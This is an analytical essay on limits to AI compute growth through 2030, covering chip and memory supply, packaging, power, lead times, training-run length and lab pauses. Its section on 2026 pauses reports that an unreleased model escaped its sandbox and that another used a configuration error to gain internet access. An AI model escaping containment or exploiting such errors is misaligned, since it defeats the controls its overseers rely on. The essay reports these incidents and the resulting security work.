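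Buyers can also get more for their money by choosing other suppliers. Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, compared with 2.3 times for the GB300. Much of this difference arises because Epoch AI prices TPUs at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's prices include its large profit margin. A shift towards custom chips would raise average performance per dollar without any advance in engineering, but the average would stop rising from this source once the shift was complete.

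Another source of past gains is lower-precision arithmetic. Computers can store a number in 32 bits or, less exactly, in 16, 8 or 4. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, because smaller numbers need less circuitry and less memory traffic. The three halvings from 32 bits to 4 give a total gain of about 8x, or 1.23x a year over a decade. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go below 4 bits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 different values, and a 2-bit number only four. Even if developers could train with single bits, they would gain only about another 4x. Epoch AI found that new number formats have taken three to four years to spread, so labs may still benefit from adopting 4-bit arithmetic for a few years.

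The move to 4 bits also affects the measured price trend. Nvidia's last two Blackwell chips have the same 8-bit speed, so each counts as about 2.5 H100e, but the newer one, the GB300, scores a third higher on performance per dollar. The extra score must come from another format, presumably 4-bit. If the GB300 counted only for its 8-bit speed, the average dollar at the end of 2025 would have bought about 18% less performance. Growth since early 2023 would then have been around 30% a year instead of 40%, comparing only the first and last quarters of the data. For converting future spending into H100e, which measures 8-bit speed, a figure closer to the 30% that Josh You assumes is therefore better than one closer to 45%.

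Energy efficiency has improved at a similar pace. Epoch AI puts the gain for leading chips at roughly 40% a year, but it also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which corresponds to only 29%. Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, a gain of 32% a year, which supports the lower figure. Because efficiency and price-performance have risen at about the same rate, a dollar's worth of new chips needs about as much electricity as a dollar's worth of older chips did.

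### Taiwan and export controls

Most of TSMC's factories are in Taiwan, so a war or blockade there could stop most new production at once, though chips TSMC had already packaged would keep shipping for about two months. TSMC is building in Arizona, Japan and Germany, but a factory abroad that makes only logic dies still depends on other plants for packaging and memory. Trends fitted to sales since 2022 don't reflect this risk, because nothing stopped production in Taiwan in those years.

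Suppose yearly additions grow 2.5x a year until the end of 2027, bringing the world stock to 137 million H100e, and a blockade then cuts additions by 90%. The stock would grow about 6% in 2028 instead of 150%. Existing chips would keep working for years, and a lab could still expand by buying compute from other companies. A scenario in which AI systems become dangerous with the compute available in 2027 would remain possible, but one that needs ten times as much by 2030 would be possible only if production recovered quickly.

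Export controls have so far changed who gets chips more than how many are made. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023, extended them to Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and partly relaxed them later that year. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

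Export controls on components can also affect American labs. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new American rules closed off that market. The rules left more HBM for American chip designers, who used nearly the entire supply in the second half of 2025. If the United States lifted the rules during the present shortage, Chinese buyers would compete for the same memory.

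Smugglers also get chips past the controls. Epoch AI estimates that they brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, about a third of China's total. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Stricter enforcement would matter in scenarios about a race between the United States and China, but China's share is too small for enforcement to change worldwide growth much.

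A dispute that interrupted ASML's deliveries to Taiwan or South Korea would be more serious, though slower to take effect. Existing factories would keep running with the machines they have, but expansion would stall.

### How much the factories could add by 2030

A rough estimate of future output can start from packaging, because the available figures cover several years and nearly all leading AI chips need it:

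H100e added in a year = packaging wafers in that year × H100e per wafer

TSMC's packaging capacity averaged about 54,000 wafers a month in 2025, or 645,000 for the year. Chip makers added about 13.3 million H100-equivalents (H100e) of compute that year, or about 21 H100e per wafer. Average packaging capacity was 2.1x its 2024 level, while compute per wafer was about 1.3x as high. Most of the growth in chip sales therefore came from expanding factories, and that expansion has slowed. Capacity grew about 2.6x during 2024 and 1.9x during 2025. Counterpoint Research's *TSMC Strengthening Foundry 2.0 Leadership Amid Strong AI and Packaging Demand* (2025) projected 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, which would be a further 1.4x increase.

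Both cases below start from that projection. They assume that each year's output equals the average of capacity at the start and end of the year, that AI chips keep their 2025 share of packaging, and that no war or new trade rule interrupts production. They also assume that buyers can pay and that memory and logic production keeps up. The stock figures do not subtract retired chips.

| | Slow expansion | Fast expansion |
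|---|---|---|
| Growth in packaging capacity after 2026 | 15% a year | 50% a year |
| Growth in H100e per wafer from 2025 | 1.3x a year | 1.6x a year |
| Added in 2026 | 27 million H100e | 34 million H100e |
| Added in 2028 | 67 million | 190 million |
| Added in 2030 | 150 million | 1.1 billion |
| World stock at the end of 2030 | 410 million | 1.9 billion |

The 1.3x comes from the change between 2024 and 2025. The 1.6x is the growth rate of performance per chip since 2015, which overstates growth per wafer because newer chips take up more space on each wafer. The two capacity growth rates are guesses, one below and one above the 43% projected for 2026.

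The amount added each year grows 1.6x annually between 2025 and 2030 in the slow case and 2.4x in the fast one. At the recent trend of 2.5x, factories would add 1.3 billion H100e in 2030, slightly more than in the fast case. Annual growth of 4x would require them to add almost 14 billion that year.

Memory makes the fast case harder to reach. If HBM's share of DRAM production doubles between 2026 and 2029 and total DRAM output grows 20% a year, which is another guess, HBM output would rise about 3.5x. In the slow case, compute additions grow 3.7x over the same three years, so chips could have almost as much memory per H100e as before. In the fast case, additions grow almost 14x, and memory per H100e would have to fall by about three quarters. By comparison, it fell by only a fifth from the H200 to the B300, which has 114 gigabytes per H100e. Designers could make chips with much less memory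 for their speed, but such chips would be better suited to training than to running agents that keep long records of their work.

Logic chips would also run short. By 2030, the fast case would require about as many advanced wafers for AI chips as TSMC and its competitors made for all purposes in 2025. The slow case would require a little over a third of that.

Industry forecasts and plans do not settle which case is closer. DIGITIMES's *Tech Forum 2025* (2025) forecast growth of 21% a year for custom AI chips and 7% for GPUs between 2025 and 2029. If those rates count chips and performance per chip rises 1.6x a year, computing power would grow 1.7x to 1.9x a year, close to the slow case. But the forecast predates the 2026 surge in demand. Broadcom wants to help finance 20 GW by the end of 2028, for OpenAI as well as Anthropic according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. With 2025 TPUs, that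 would amount to about 24 million H100e, roughly a fifth of what the slow case adds in 2027 and 2028 combined, so even a plan of this size is compatible with slow expansion.

Customers have already reserved so much memory that compute additions in 2027 and 2028 will probably grow more slowly than 2.5x a year, unless Rubin and its competitors deliver far more compute per gigabyte. Growth in 2029 and 2030 depends more on factories that manufacturers are only now starting to build.

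## Whether enough electricity can be found

Every new chip needs electricity, and a large training run needs it for tens of thousands of chips at once. The peak demand of a run is

power = number of chips × watts per chip × server overhead × site overhead

An H100 chip uses 700 watts. Server equipment roughly doubles that, and cooling and other loads at the site add 10–30% to the total, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an electricity industry research group, and Epoch AI. At those rates, 100,000 H100s need 150–180 megawatts (MW). Colossus 1 had a peak capacity of about 150 MW when xAI trained Grok 3 there, equal to 5% of the local utility's peak demand. OpenAI's cluster for GPT-4 drew 22 MW.

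Grok 3 took about 20 times as much compute as GPT-4 but only about seven times as much power. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, and a longer run spreads the same work over more days. In growth factors:

growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

Compute grows 4x a year, efficiency 1.4x and run length 1.26x, so power should grow about 2.3x a year. The measured power of the largest runs grew 2.2x a year from 2018 to 2025.

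### The forecast of 4–16 gigawatts

EPRI and Epoch AI used the same formula to forecast the largest single run of 2030:

| Input | Recent growth a year | Assumed growth to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2x | 4.2x (3.6–4.9x) |
| Energy efficiency | 1.26–1.40x | 1.33–1.52x |
| Length of training run | 1.26–1.5x | 1.1–1.2x |

The lower efficiency figure averages two historical trends, and the higher one adds a one-off doubling from 8-bit training, spread over the five years. The forecasters expect training runs to lengthen more slowly because many already last about 100 days and labs want to release models quickly. A run of more than 14 or 15 months would also do worse than one that started later on better hardware and finished at the same time.

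Sampling from these ranges many times gave power growth of 2.6x a year, with the middle 80% of results between 2.2x and 2.9x. The largest run would grow from about 100 MW in early 2025 to 1–2 gigawatts (GW) by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030.

The result depends mainly on the first row. If compute grows 4.2x a year from Grok 3, the largest run at the start of 2030 would use about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If compute instead grew 2.5x a year, as fast as chip sales, the largest run's power would grow only about 1.5x a year and stay below 1 GW. The forecasters also concede that if runs stop getting longer, labs may accept slower compute growth instead of building bigger clusters. They did not model supply in detail, and Epoch AI doubts that the upper end of the range is feasible by 2030.

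### What today's sites can draw

One site already has enough power for a 1 GW run. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle at 1,037 MW in November 2026, Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. These figures cover only the computing hardware, and cooling and other loads typically add 20–40%. About 80% of the estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top two by electrical power is uncertain, though Colossus 2 leads in computing capacity.

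Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3x a year. The record for computing power has grown 3.3x a year, and the ratio between the two, about 1.4x, matches the yearly gain in efficiency. If the power trend continues, the largest site will have about 3.6 GW in the spring of 2028. The largest that Epoch AI tracks for that date, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should have 2.3 GW. But Epoch AI lists a site only once construction has started, and *AI data centers* notes that the largest ones have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, so a bigger site could still open late in 2028.

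The Abilene campus suggests that large projects can keep roughly to schedule. In August 2025, EPRI and Epoch AI listed it at 1.2 GW and planned for 2026. Oracle had delivered six of its eight buildings by September 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around November 1, according to *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026). With a typical allowance for cooling, the campus would then draw a little under 1.2 GW.

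AI data centers worldwide had about 30 GW of capacity in the last quarter of 2025, roughly the peak demand of New York State. The EPRI paper had assumed 10 GW for 2025 and projected more than 100 GW by 2030. Starting from 30 GW, growth of a third a year would be enough to reach that level.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects slower growth. Its *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that electricity consumption by all data centers rose 17% that year, against 3% for electricity demand as a whole, and that consumption by AI-focused sites rose even faster. The IEA expects AI-focused sites to triple their electricity use by 2030. Under that forecast, if efficiency improves 30–40% a year, compute could grow only 1.6x to 1.7x a year.

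The next table compares that forecast with the slow and fast cases for chip production. It assumes that the stock of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 needed 30 GW, that the efficiency of the whole stock improves 30–40% a year, and that the United States keeps its 72% share of the world's AI compute. The IEA row also assumes that capacity grows as fast as consumption.

| Path to the end of 2030 | Growth in compute stock | World AI power | US AI power |
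|---|---|---|---|
| IEA forecast | 11–16x | 90 GW | 65 GW |
| Slow chip expansion | 20x | 110–160 GW | 80–120 GW |
| Fast chip expansion | 95x | 530–770 GW | 380–550 GW |

Total generating capacity in the United States is about 1,300 GW. In the fast case, AI alone would need the equivalent of 30–40% of that.

### What holds up new supply

In the United States, requests to connect 200 MW or more to the grid take over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. New connections often need transformers and transmission lines that take years to build, and even the highest-capacity American lines carry only 6–7 GW over long distances. Utilities also hesitate to build for a single huge customer that might go bankrupt. In Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck*, the finance scholar Juan Arismendi-Zambrano blames the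 shortage mostly on such local bottlenecks and less on a global lack of electricity. He says campuses are growing faster than grids and approvals.

The queues exaggerate demand because developers file several requests for the same project to see which site gets power first. McKinsey's *Powering AI* finds that requests from large users add up to nine times the demand it expects in 2030. The queue at ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, is 474 GW, more than five times the grid's record peak. A Texas law passed in 2025 makes applicants prove that they control a site, pay for most of the grid upgrades and disclose duplicate requests. Removing speculative projects could shorten the wait for real ones, but it would not add power lines or power plants.

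Gas turbines are the usual source of fast new power. The three largest manufacturers, GE Vernova, Siemens and Mitsubishi Heavy, have about 85% of the market. *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (Epoch AI, 2025) adds up the production plans of the first two and gets more than 200 GW by 2030. But American customers provide only 20–40% of the manufacturers' revenue. At those shares, the United States would get 40–80 GW of the 200 GW, and grid planners count on only about 80% of gas capacity at peak times. GE Vernova has orders into 2028 and says only a small portion of them relates to data centers. AI companies may be able to buy other customers' places in line, as they can with logic wafers.

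### The Texas approval pause

Governments can also withhold approval. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered Texas regulators and ERCOT to audit all data centers waiting to connect to the grid, and halted new connections in the meantime (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). On September 21 he also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for them. Both Democrats and Republicans had been fighting local projects over grid reliability, pollution from gas generators and water use in a dry state.

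The permit pause lasted eight weeks. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that the agency still cleared some permits during the pause, then suspended them and shut down its automated filing system. The agency resumed normal review on November 16. The first new permit appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion data center at Starbase.

Abbott had lost reelection two weeks earlier. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office on January 19 and has promised an immediate moratorium until lawmakers pass stricter rules, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. ERCOT plans to present its audit findings on December 10.

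The pause has probably had little effect on compute so far, because sites that already had approval kept growing. If Epoch AI's date is right, the last two Abilene buildings opened during the pause. A moratorium lasting a year or more would affect sites due in 2028 and later, unless developers could move them to other states.

### Generating on site and cutting demand at peak times

Kern finds that the Texas projects now going ahead have a customer and their own power, including a gas plant that Chevron is building for Microsoft without a grid connection. xAI had already rented gas turbines for its Memphis site and run some before it had permits. Developers often choose small turbines derived from jet engines, which arrive sooner than large ones but can cost over 50% more. On-site gas avoids the connection queue, but the generators still need air permits, which is why the September pause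 in Texas affected them too. On-site gas is also hard to scale, because a gigawatt of generation needs a large pipeline. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid power.

Solar panels are quick to make, and the United States installed 40 GW of them in 2024. Five more years at that rate would add 200 GW, which Epoch AI counts as only 40 GW of data center capacity because panels produce nothing at night. Batteries can store some of the daytime output, and the country added about 20 GW of them between 2024 and 2025. One proposal is to build solar panels, batteries and some backup gas next to each data center in about two years, with no grid connection. For scale, 2 GW of panels would cover an area the size of Manhattan. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI knew of no plan for a gigawatt-scale site that would run mainly on solar power.

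Data centers can also use capacity that the grid already has. Utilities build for the hottest or coldest hours of the year, so much of their equipment is idle the rest of the time. In a 2025 study that Epoch AI cites, Norris and colleagues calculated that the American grid could take another 76 GW of data centers if those data centers cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, spread over about 85 hours. A cut of 1% would make room for 126 GW.

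Google has agreed to such cuts in Indiana and Tennessee, and the Texas law requires large new users to accept disconnection in an emergency. But when PJM, the largest American grid operator, proposed mandatory cuts if too few data centers volunteered, technology companies objected that existing customers faced no such obligation. Epoch AI also warns that nobody knows how well the method works close to 100 GW.

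### Spreading a run over several sites

A developer who can't get 10 GW in one place could link smaller sites. Epoch AI worked through an example with 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas plant with 300–800 MW to spare, connected by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The sites would exchange updates after every training step.

The example model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion, which takes about 1.8 million steps. To finish in 100 days, each step can last 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI allows up to 5% more for communication, or about 0.25 seconds. At 16 bits per parameter and a bandwidth of 6 × 10¹⁵ bits per second, the time for each exchange is

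0.024 + (16 × 72 × 10¹²) / (6 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.22 seconds

where 0.024 seconds is the time light needs to travel through the fibre. The bandwidth is 30 times that of a large transatlantic cable, yet the fibre and switches would cost only about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of constructing the data centers.

Batch size is the weakest assumption. DeepSeek-V3 used batches of at most 63 million tokens. At that size, the run would need 17 times as many steps, each taking 0.27 seconds. Communication could then lengthen the run by 80% if the chips had to wait for every exchange. More bandwidth would shorten the exchanges, but not below 0.024 seconds each. Companies have so far tried multi-site training only at a much smaller scale. Google's multi-site Gemini runs spanned several metropolitan areas, and Nvidia has tested a model with 340 billion parameters on two sites 1,000 kilometres apart.

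Linked sites also have more points of failure, need more complicated software and require permits from several states. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build single sites as large as they can and to spread a training run across sites only when they have to. Microsoft and Google are already building linked gigawatt-scale sites, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). But linking sites doesn't reduce the total power a run needs. The gas plants in the example have spare capacity because the grid keeps them for peak hours, so a data center relying on one would have to cut its demand in those hours.

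### Whether power is the binding limit

*The AI Power Surge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, judges that finance and chip production are manageable and that power is the hard constraint. According to Fortune (2025), Goldman Sachs has warned that the strained American grid could severely limit the industry's growth. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy.

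The 55-month waits and the spread of local opposition support this view, but the part about chips is less convincing now, given the memory shortage. In China, plentiful electricity has not made up for a shortage of advanced chips. Visitors to its AI centers found that people there took energy for granted, yet Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2.

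Epoch AI argues that power will delay data centers by months rather than years. The chips in a frontier data center cost roughly ten times as much as its power, so tripling the price of power would raise the combined cost by less than 20%. Companies that can afford the chips can also afford expensive turbines, batteries or generators. Bengio and colleagues agree, with less confidence, that growth is feasible until around 2030.

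The cost argument is strong where a higher price brings faster delivery, as with small turbines, or leads another buyer to give up its claim. It is weaker where the obstacle is a state moratorium or a transmission line that crosses many people's land. A constant delay of a few months also matters less than a slower growth rate. If every new site opens six months late, compute follows the same curve half a year later. But if each doubling of the record for site power takes 13 months instead of ten, the record grows 1.9x a year instead of 2.3x.

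How much power AI needs is a bigger source of disagreement than it first appears. Epoch AI argues that the United States could supply about 100 GW for AI by 2030. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, despite its title, cites industry data showing that over 80 GW of American data center capacity already in development could come online by then. Either amount would roughly meet the demand from slow chip expansion. If AI got all the gas, solar and flexible capacity described above, it would have perhaps 150–180 GW, less than half of what the fast case requires.

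Epoch AI's conclusion is therefore convincing if memory and packaging already limit growth in yearly additions to about 1.6x, but not if yearly additions keep growing 2.5x. At 2.5x, American AI data centers would need 100 GW during 2028, two years earlier than Epoch AI assumed.

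## Construction times, training length and deliberate pauses

Shortages of memory, packaging and electricity limit how much compute anyone can install by a given date. Growth can also slow without these shortages if each expansion takes longer to build than the one before, training runs stop getting longer, or labs decide to wait.

### Longer waits for larger projects

In September 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI predicted that leading labs' compute would soon grow more slowly. They argue that investors know a thousandfold expansion would cost at least a thousand times as much, but not what it would earn. They therefore expect investors to pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion and decide on the next one only after seeing what the resulting products earn. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip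 makers reacted with disbelief.

Larger expansions also depend on things that take longer to build, so investors wait longer for each answer. Edelman and Ho estimate these lead times:

| What a lab needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | about zero |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
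| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A customer can reserve several hundred chips from a cloud company within days. Meta waited six months for the 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips it bought. Upgrading a factory takes about two years because ASML needs 12 to 18 months to deliver its machines, and engineers then have to install them and get production running well. Edelman and Ho estimate that a new factory takes about three years to build, plus time for permits.

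A straight line through the midpoints of the table rises by roughly one year per tenfold increase in investment, which is also their best guess. But the evidence is thin for the scale that matters most. Lead times hardly change between $10 billion and $30 billion, so the estimate for larger investments depends almost entirely on the last row. Chip and memory makers also build factories for many customers, and they can start before any single lab has $300 billion to spend. Still, some much smaller projects have lead times of about four years, such as SK Hynix's $13 billion plant.

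### From 2030 to 2035

Edelman and Ho put OpenAI's compute at over $15 billion and its growth at 2.2x a year, based on yearly spending of about $6 billion in mid-2024 and $13 billion in mid-2025. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, Edelman and Ho expect it around 2035.

Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases. One extra year for each would delay the cluster only to late 2032. Edelman and Ho write that the delays accumulate, but they give no formula. Their result follows if every expansion of 2.2x takes longer than the last. Suppose such an expansion takes one year at first and 1 + kx years after x tenfold increases, where k is the extra lead time per tenfold increase. Reaching n tenfold increases then takes

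years = (n + k × n² / 2) / log₁₀ 2.2

With n = 1.82 and k = 1, this gives 5.3 years for the original trend plus 4.9 years of delay.

The estimate of k varies even within the essay. Edelman and Ho's main estimate is that lead times rise by about twelve months per tenfold increase, but in their caveats they write that the rise might be four months "instead of 8 months". The table shows when the trillion-dollar cluster would arrive for each value, starting from mid-2025.

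| Extra lead time per tenfold increase | Each delay counted once | Delays accumulate with every expansion |
|---|---|---|
| None | late 2030 | late 2030 |
| 4 months | mid-2031 | mid-2032 |
| 8 months | early 2032 | early 2034 |
| 12 months | late 2032 | late 2035 |

Whether delays accumulate matters as much as their length. They accumulate if investors wait for each expansion to earn money before ordering the next. If a lab instead orders its next data center while the last is still under construction, a longer lead time postpones the new capacity once, and growth then continues at the old rate.

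Edelman and Ho acknowledge that investors may not have to wait. Better benchmarks could show what a model is worth before anyone deploys it, and companies can apply for permits before they have the money. Lead times can also shrink. xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days, and a government that treated AI as a wartime project could speed up construction by paying more up front. Automation might eventually speed it up too. Edelman and Ho also admit they may have missed some bottlenecks, such as the time it takes to train enough workers. They are confident that growth will slow, but not about how much.

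### What has happened since the forecast

Data centers have taken no longer to build than the table suggests. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years for the sites that Epoch AI tracks, and Epoch AI (2025) found that gigawatt-scale sites can take two years or less. These construction times exclude the months that developers first spend on planning and contracts, because Epoch AI starts counting when work on the land begins.

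In their essay, Edelman and Ho used Meta's Hyperion as an example and expected it in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after its planning began. Cottier now expects it in January 2028.

Labs' compute spending has also grown faster than the forecast. With k = 1, the formula implies that a lab's spending doubles in the first year and grows 1.7x in the second. OpenAI's is growing 3x a year and Anthropic's 4x, so even the 2.2x trend, which assumes no delays, was too low. Investors did not wait for returns either, as Epoch AI's account of Anthropic's $50 billion project shows.

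This is weaker evidence against the forecast than it looks. If large sites take two years to build, the compute that arrived in 2026 came mostly from decisions made before Edelman and Ho published. OpenAI and Anthropic could also grow by renting chips that other companies already had, which requires no construction. Factory lead times affect the world's supply of new chips, which grew only 2.5x a year. The forecast was wrong about the leading labs in 2026, but it may still be right about world supply towards 2030, when growth will depend on factories that companies are starting to build now.

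Edelman and Ho apply the argument to a lab's total compute, not to its largest training run. They thought labs could keep increasing training compute 5x a year for another one to two years by using a larger share of their chips for training. On that estimate, labs would no longer be able to do this by some point between late 2026 and late 2027.

### Why long training runs stop paying

Labs have also increased training compute by making training runs longer. Epoch AI estimates that this accounts for about a third of the growth since 2018.

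Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, modelled when longer runs stop paying. A lab with a fixed budget wants the best possible model by a certain date and has to choose when to start. An earlier start gives the chips more time to work. A later start gets more computing power per dollar and better algorithms, which achieve the same result with less compute. If these two improvements together grow at a continuous rate g, then

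effective compute by the deadline ∝ length × e^(−g × length)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". This is largest when the run lasts 1/g years. With hardware improvements alone, the 2022 estimates gave a best length of 3.6 years. Adding improvements in algorithms cut it to 1.2 years. Epoch AI later updated the rates to 1.35x a year for hardware and 3x a year for algorithms, which gives

1 / (ln 1.35 + ln 3) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

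with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

Nothing abrupt happens at 8.6 months. The same formula shows how little a lab loses by choosing another length:

| Length of run | Effective compute, compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 50% |
| 4 months | 80% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |

A lab that lengthens its run from 4 to 8.6 months gains only a quarter, and it can't use its chips for other work during the extra months. Sevilla and colleagues also point out that unpredictable progress makes a long commitment riskier, and that hardware failures and bugs interrupt large runs. Meta's log for its OPT language model shows that engineers couldn't keep a cluster of 128 servers training for more than a day or two at a time. So most labs will probably stop well short of the theoretical best length.

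Labs do not work towards fixed deadlines, but Sevilla and colleagues argue that many labs start runs at different times, so the largest new model in any quarter will tend to come from whichever lab chose closest to the best training length. Their model fits poorly when a lab rents its chips and needs only a small part of what is available. Such a lab does better to wait and then train briefly on many more chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, but under long contracts and in such large amounts that their position is closer to an owner's.

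Growing budgets give a lab another reason to wait. Epoch AI leaves them out of the 8.6-month estimate because engineers can add newly bought chips during a run. In May 2026, however, Sevilla and colleagues added to the original analysis a case in which the lab can add chips but has to keep the algorithm it started with. At the 2022 rates, the best length in that case was 10.2 months instead of 14.6. With the newer rates for hardware and algorithms in the same equation, and budgets still growing 2.8x a year, it falls to about 6.6 months. The nine-month limit may therefore be slightly too high.

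Algorithmic progress has the largest effect on the best training length and is hard to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates, equivalent to about 2.8x, 3x and 4x a year. With these estimates, the best length is between seven and nine months. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a critique of the model, recalculates its limits with a newer estimate of algorithmic progress and gets about ten months, or 5.4 months when budgets also grow.

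### When the limit arrives

Epoch AI based its figure of 1.4x yearly growth in training time on 38 large language models. On that trend, runs would reach the theoretical limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The early end of that interval has already passed. If runs have settled at about two months, as *AI in 2030* reports, they stopped lengthening well before the limit.

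Without longer runs, the 5x trend in training compute would fall to

5 / 1.4 ≈ 3.6x a year

unless labs add chips faster to compensate. Epoch AI suggests that they could do this by building clusters more quickly or by spreading a run over several of them. Both options bring back the constraints on memory and power.

A lab that now trains for two months could quadruple its training compute without buying more chips by running the same ones for eight months. The model would gain less than the raw total suggests, because the chips and methods would be older by the end, and the lab could do this only once. A jump in the record for training compute after a long period without growth would therefore not by itself show that the chip supply was growing faster.

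### Pauses in training during 2026

Labs also slowed down on purpose in 2026. OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The company also moved resources to safety work, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had made temporary changes to its own pace by early September.

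OpenAI paused again later that month, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of the most capable models resumed on October 1.

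*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in its latest delay, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the initial run on very large amounts of data, for its next model by at least six weeks and may postpone it further. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Dario Amodei gives the dates, from November to January. Amodei writes that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the trained parameters) from theft, and that no security incident prompted the decision.

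Outsiders cannot check the dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the run begin. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October prospectus. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes Anthropic postponed something.

These pauses have a small effect compared with a year's growth. If training compute grows 5x a year, losing 11 days leaves it about 5% below trend, and losing six weeks leaves it about 17% below. Growth would slow to about 4.2x a year only if the whole industry lost six weeks every year.

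A postponed run can end up larger. Anthropic keeps receiving chips while it waits, and if its compute grows 4x a year, it will have 17% more after six weeks. If the run uses the same share of its chips for the same length of time, it will use 17% more compute than it would have in November.

### Pausing training and buying chips

There is no sign that the pauses reduced purchases. Both of OpenAI's pauses fell almost entirely in the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute, and Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, 65% more than in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*. Companies had ordered most of this capacity long before the pauses, so the figures cannot show whether labs have since placed fewer orders. Anthropic's prospectus, which mentions the pretraining delay, nevertheless lists commitments of $895.4 billion.

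A lab that pauses training still pays for its chips under long contracts, so it has a reason to use them to serve customers, run smaller experiments or do safety research. Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule. Tech Trenches notes that the company released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. Holding back a finished model affects income more directly than postponing a training run does, and a lab with less income would eventually order fewer chips. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, but its revenue grew so quickly in those months that any loss is hard to see.

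### Calls to slow the whole industry

A single company will find it hard to sustain a voluntary pause while its rivals keep going. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports the reply that the industry could stop this work itself. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) reports that in September Amodei called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that pacing had to become predictable and verifiable.

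Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, contains more specific proposals. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days, as Tech Trenches reports. He also asks for risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators inside the labs. The waiting periods are meant to slow the loop in which AI systems improve their successors. They do not limit the number of chips a lab may own or the size of its next training run.

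Amodei still rejects a full halt as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might take the lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. Amodei has not answered, so it is unclear how much of his objection is about competition. The chip limits he supports apply to China, through three export-control bills.

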